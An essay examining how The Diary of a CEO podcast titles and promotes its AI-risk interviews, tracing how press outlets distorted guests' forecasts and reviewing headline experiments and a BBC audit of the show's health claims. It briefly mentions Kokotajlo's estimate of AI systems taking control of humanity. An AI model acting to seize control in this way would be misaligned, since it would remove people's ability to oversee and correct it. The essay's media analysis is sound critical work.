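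Viewers often hear the AI companies' case only through Bartlett's questions. He tells Harris that he has been inviting Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for two years without success. But Bartlett is not neutral. In the same interview he says he finds it hard to be hopeful and has come to believe that nothing will improve without public pressure, although he also invests in AI.

At times Bartlett supports a guest's evidence with his own. Harris says a co-founder of a leading AI company told someone he would accept a 20% chance of everyone dying for an 80% chance of utopia. Bartlett replies that he heard almost exactly the same thing from a friend, who had heard it from the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Neither names the founder, and neither heard the remark first-hand. If they are talking about the same man, Bartlett's story is not independent confirmation of Harris's.

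## What is known about the effect on audiences

No published study appears to have measured what people believe about AI before and after they watch an episode of The Diary of a CEO, or what they take from a title they scroll past. The evidence is indirect, mainly news coverage of the interviews, a BBC investigation of the show's health episodes, and experiments with headlines on other websites.

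### Which claims became news

The Diary Of A CEO released its interview with Roman Yampolskiy, *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), on 4 September 2025. The title also promised proof that we live in a simulation, and the description mentioned the end of humanity and a possible third world war. Before 6 p.m. that day, the entertainment site LADbible had published Nair's *AI expert reveals the only jobs that will still exist in 2030* (2025), whose headline kept the part about jobs and left out the simulation.

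Most other outlets led with a number. Shibu reported in Entrepreneur (*AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed*) that Yampolskiy expects AGI by 2027 and 99% unemployment by 2030. Windows Central's *AI expert Roman Yampolskiy warns of 99% job loss by 2030* took the same forecast from Business Insider, and a business-school blog, RSM (2025), took it from Entrepreneur, so a count of these stories would exaggerate how many journalists had listened to the interview.

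The forecast also changed as it spread. Northeast Herald, an Indian regional site, dated the 99% job loss to 2027 in its headline, although the quotation underneath says "in five years". 2027 is Yampolskiy's date for AGI. The site introduced this mistake, since the show's own title had said 2030.

Some of the coverage gave readers context that the title didn't. Fortune (2025) set Yampolskiy's 99% figure beside a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that unemployment could reach 20% over the same five years. RSM pointed out that a technology can exist for years before most employers adopt it. This is a serious objection because Yampolskiy moves quickly from what work machines will be able to do to how many people will be unemployed.

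Mo Gawdat's August 2025 interview led to a similar story. In *AI is gutting workforces*, Burleigh (2025) reported for Fortune that he called the idea of AI creating new jobs "100% crap" and expects AI to replace most incompetent chief executives too. She also reported his argument that there was "absolutely nothing wrong with AI" and that the fault lies with human values, above all a form of capitalism that profits from cheap labour. But the article quotes no economist on whether he is right about jobs. It also doesn't address the obvious problem with his proposal to replace "evil" leaders with AI, that somebody would have to choose the AI.

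At least some press coverage of Geoffrey Hinton's warnings focused more on jobs than on extinction, which the show had stressed. The description of The Diary of a CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025) promised to explain "a real 20% chance" of human extinction. NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton, Godfather of AI, Warns* led with vanishing jobs and his advice to become a plumber, and mentioned the threat to human existence more briefly. It also linked to an earlier story that gave Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20%, so the show had used the top of his range.

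A guest's later warnings can't always be traced to the podcast. On 2 June 2026, the day after the show released another Gawdat interview, an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, added an entry on his forecasts. The timing suggests a connection, but the entry, *Ex-Google X Executive Warns of Imminent Global Disruption from AI*, doesn't mention the show. According to the entry, Gawdat warned that AGI could arrive by 2027, whereas The Diary of a CEO advertised his view that AGI "has already arrived". The entry either misreports the interview or is based on something else. AI software wrote both the summary and the reasons for classing the warning as a "hazard", a label for events that could plausibly lead to harm, so the label isn't evidence that anyone at the OECD checked the forecast.

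Two years before Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on the show in July 2026, the New York Post (2024) had reported his 70% estimate, citing *The New York Times*, as the probability that advanced AI would "destroy or severely harm humanity". This wording supports reading the number as including severe harm as well as extinction. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, reports that Kokotajlo corrected himself in the interview to say that extinction was only one possibility within the 70%. Hamamoto works for a Japanese company that sells AI services and wrote the article with AI help.

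Hamamoto thinks the most neglected part of the interview is Kokotajlo's fear that a handful of people could control an army of obedient AI copies. This danger would remain even if engineers learned to make AI do as it is told. The 70% figure does not include this danger, since it concerns AI systems taking control. Hamamoto blames confusion about the figure on careless audiences, but the show's own description made the same mistake.

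In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) reported another warning from Kokotajlo, who had in fact left OpenAI more than two years earlier. It appeared two months after his interview and one day after Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which described an online panic set off by the resignation post of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. According to Axios, millions of people had just discovered that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Bartlett's show had been advertising similar odds since at least June 2025. The show may have prepared some of the public for the panic, but it clearly had not reached everyone, and nobody can separate its effect from that of Coxon's post.

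### The BBC's check of health episodes

The closest thing to an audit of the show covers its health claims. In December 2024, the BBC's *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast* reported on the 23 health episodes released between April and November that year. Its journalists identified the 15 that contained potentially harmful claims and checked those claims with four experts: a cancer researcher, a specialist in public confidence in healthcare, a diabetes adviser and a surgeon. They counted a claim as harmful if following it as advice could damage someone's health.

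They found an average of 14 harmful claims per episode across the 15 episodes, or about 210 in all. That average doesn't describe the show's health coverage as a whole, because the BBC had already set aside the other eight episodes. If those contained no harmful claims, the average across all 23 would still be about nine.

The claims included that diet can "reverse" autism and that Covid was an engineered weapon. One guest, Thomas Seyfried, promoted a ketogenic diet for cancer and said that chemotherapy and radiotherapy add only a month or two of life. Bartlett did not react. He defended his decision to air the views of Aseem Malhotra, a doctor who called the Covid vaccine "a net negative for society", saying that the truth is "usually somewhere in the middle". In a separate check, *Doctor makes misleading Covid vaccine claims on Diary of a CEO podcast*, the British fact-checking charity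 Full Fact found two misleading claims about vaccines in the Malhotra interview.

Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that it researches guests thoroughly and offers them freedom of expression, and that the show includes people the team may not agree with. It complained that the BBC had looked at a "limited proportion" of nearly 400 guests. The London Economic, which was scathing about Bartlett, also quoted the company as saying the BBC had used those guests to build a "broader, partial narrative".

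The company is right that 23 episodes can't represent the whole show, but the BBC set out to examine health, and it looked at every health episode in an eight-month period. The company's reply, as reported, did not dispute any particular finding. A stronger objection would be that the BBC had no comparison group, since other health podcasts might do as badly or worse.

None of this shows that the AI episodes are inaccurate. A doctor can check a claim about chemotherapy against survival figures, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2030, and the AI guests include some of the most distinguished scientists in their field. The interviewing and packaging are similar, however. Bartlett let Seyfried's claim pass much as he let Gawdat's claims about machine consciousness pass in 2023. One of the health titles the BBC reproduced contains "We've Been Lied To About Medication!", and a year later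 Stuart Russell's interview went out with "We've Been Lied To About AI!"

There seems to be no comparable audit of the AI episodes. Fact-checkers could do one if they checked only claims about the present, not forecasts. Such claims include ChatGPT's supposed IQ and what happened in a particular safety test. They could also compare each probability in a title or description with what the guest said.

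### Experiments on headlines

Much of what researchers know about headline wording comes from Upworthy, an American website known for uplifting viral stories. Between January 2013 and April 2015, it ran about 32,500 randomised tests, showing visitors different combinations of headline and image for the same article. The published archive covers more than 538 million showings.

Each test was small. According to *LOLA* (2024), which used the archive to study how to run such experiments, a typical combination was shown 3,569 times and clicked 54 times, a click-through rate of 1.52%. At that size, one headline's click-through rate has to exceed another's by more than a third before chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can detect the effect of a single word only by pooling thousands of tests.

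*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) found that, in Upworthy's headline tests, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. This is a relative increase, so it would lift Upworthy's average from 1.52% to about 1.555%, or 35 more clicks for every 100,000 showings. To detect that difference in a single test, Upworthy would have needed to show each headline more than 900,000 times. Words expressing sadness slightly raised clicks, while words expressing fear slightly lowered them.

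Some of the archive's data has a reliability problem. After the archive's maintainers issued an update about it in 2024, *TEA-Time* (2026), a paper on whether experimental results hold at later dates, excluded every test from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. Robertson and her colleagues published before the update.

Other work suggests that the effect of sensational wording depends on the audience. *How-to Present News on Social Media* (2020) analysed how news organisations reworded their headlines for Twitter. Rewording a sober headline as clickbait probably brought *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and HuffPost more likes, retweets and replies, but it brought Fox News fewer replies. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) distinguishes text optimised for clicks from text in a "clickbait style", with words like "awesome", and notes that this style, which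 annoys some readers, may not attract the most clicks. Bartlett's capital letters and exclamation marks are in this style. Research on Upworthy's readers can't show that they work on his viewers, though his team's own tests may.

In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues gave people articles under headlines that were not false but stressed a minor point over the main one. Participants' memories and inferences were affected by the headlines, even though they had read the full articles. The researchers suggested that a headline steers people towards one interpretation, which they then struggle to correct.

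If the same thing happens with podcasts, someone who clicks on a title about a 70% chance of disaster could hear Kokotajlo's explanation and still come away with the wrong idea. But listening to a two-hour conversation is very different from reading a short article. The guest has many chances to correct a first impression, though the viewer may stop listening before the correction comes.

None of these experiments used The Diary of a CEO. In a fairly cheap study, researchers could randomly assign people to see only the title of the Kokotajlo interview, or to watch the interview under either its original title or a plainer one. They could then ask everyone how likely Kokotajlo thinks human extinction is.

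### Critics and defenders

Matt Lakajev made the harshest criticism of the show's testing in June 2026. He told Lee, writing for the Australian trade publication Mediaweek, that people look first for danger, then for something they recognise, then for novelty, before they have put a thought into words. If a team split-tests forever, he said, "it'll either be World War III or porn." As an example, he said the show had promoted an interview with the geopolitical analyst Jiang Xueqin as an announcement of World War III, although Jiang said no such thing.

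Lakajev runs Seven Figure Creators, a business for people who make online content, so he knows the techniques but also gains from being seen as an authority on them. He offered no test results, and Upworthy is a counterexample, since it tested headlines on an enormous scale and became known for heart-warming stories. Repeated testing pushes a show towards whatever scores best with its audience on the chosen measure, which could be alarm but doesn't have to be. Lakajev is more convincing when he says that views and retention don't measure what a programme gives back to society.

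Journalists who have written about the show as a whole disagree about Bartlett's interviewing. *The London Economic* accused him of shirking a presenter's duty to challenge and check what guests say. Miranda Sawyer, reviewing the podcast for *The Guardian* in 2023, called him a superb interviewer, though she found the format flimsy.

The case for the show is stronger than its critics tend to allow. Hinton, Russell and Bengio have spent years trying to get the public to take AI risk seriously, and Bartlett gave each of them a long conversation in front of an audience that few scientists ever reach. The interviews are free, so a viewer who distrusts a title can listen to everything the guest said, which is rarely possible with a newspaper quotation. A sober title might be more accurate but persuade far fewer people to listen, which would be a real loss if Russell is even roughly right about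 the danger. The scientists probably thought the audience was worth reaching, since they took part, but they may not have liked the titles.

Bartlett's spokesperson also argued that holding a host responsible for every opinion a guest expresses is "a fundamental misunderstanding of the long-form interview format". This is a reasonable defence of the conversation, because an interviewer who had to refute each doubtful claim would rarely get through a guest's argument, and listeners can disagree for themselves.

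This is a poor defence of the packaging, because the guest doesn't write it. The show itself made the apparent error about Kokotajlo's 70%, and people hear the correction only if they play the full interview and reach the right part. The chapter on the odds of extinction begins almost 41 minutes in.

The show attaches documents it calls an "independent fact check" to some episodes, which could be a remedy, but the Kokotajlo episode doesn't have one. Its description links to his forecast *AI 2027*, his proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* and a reading list on AI risk. Viewers can use these to learn more about his case, but none of them is a check on the show's own wording.
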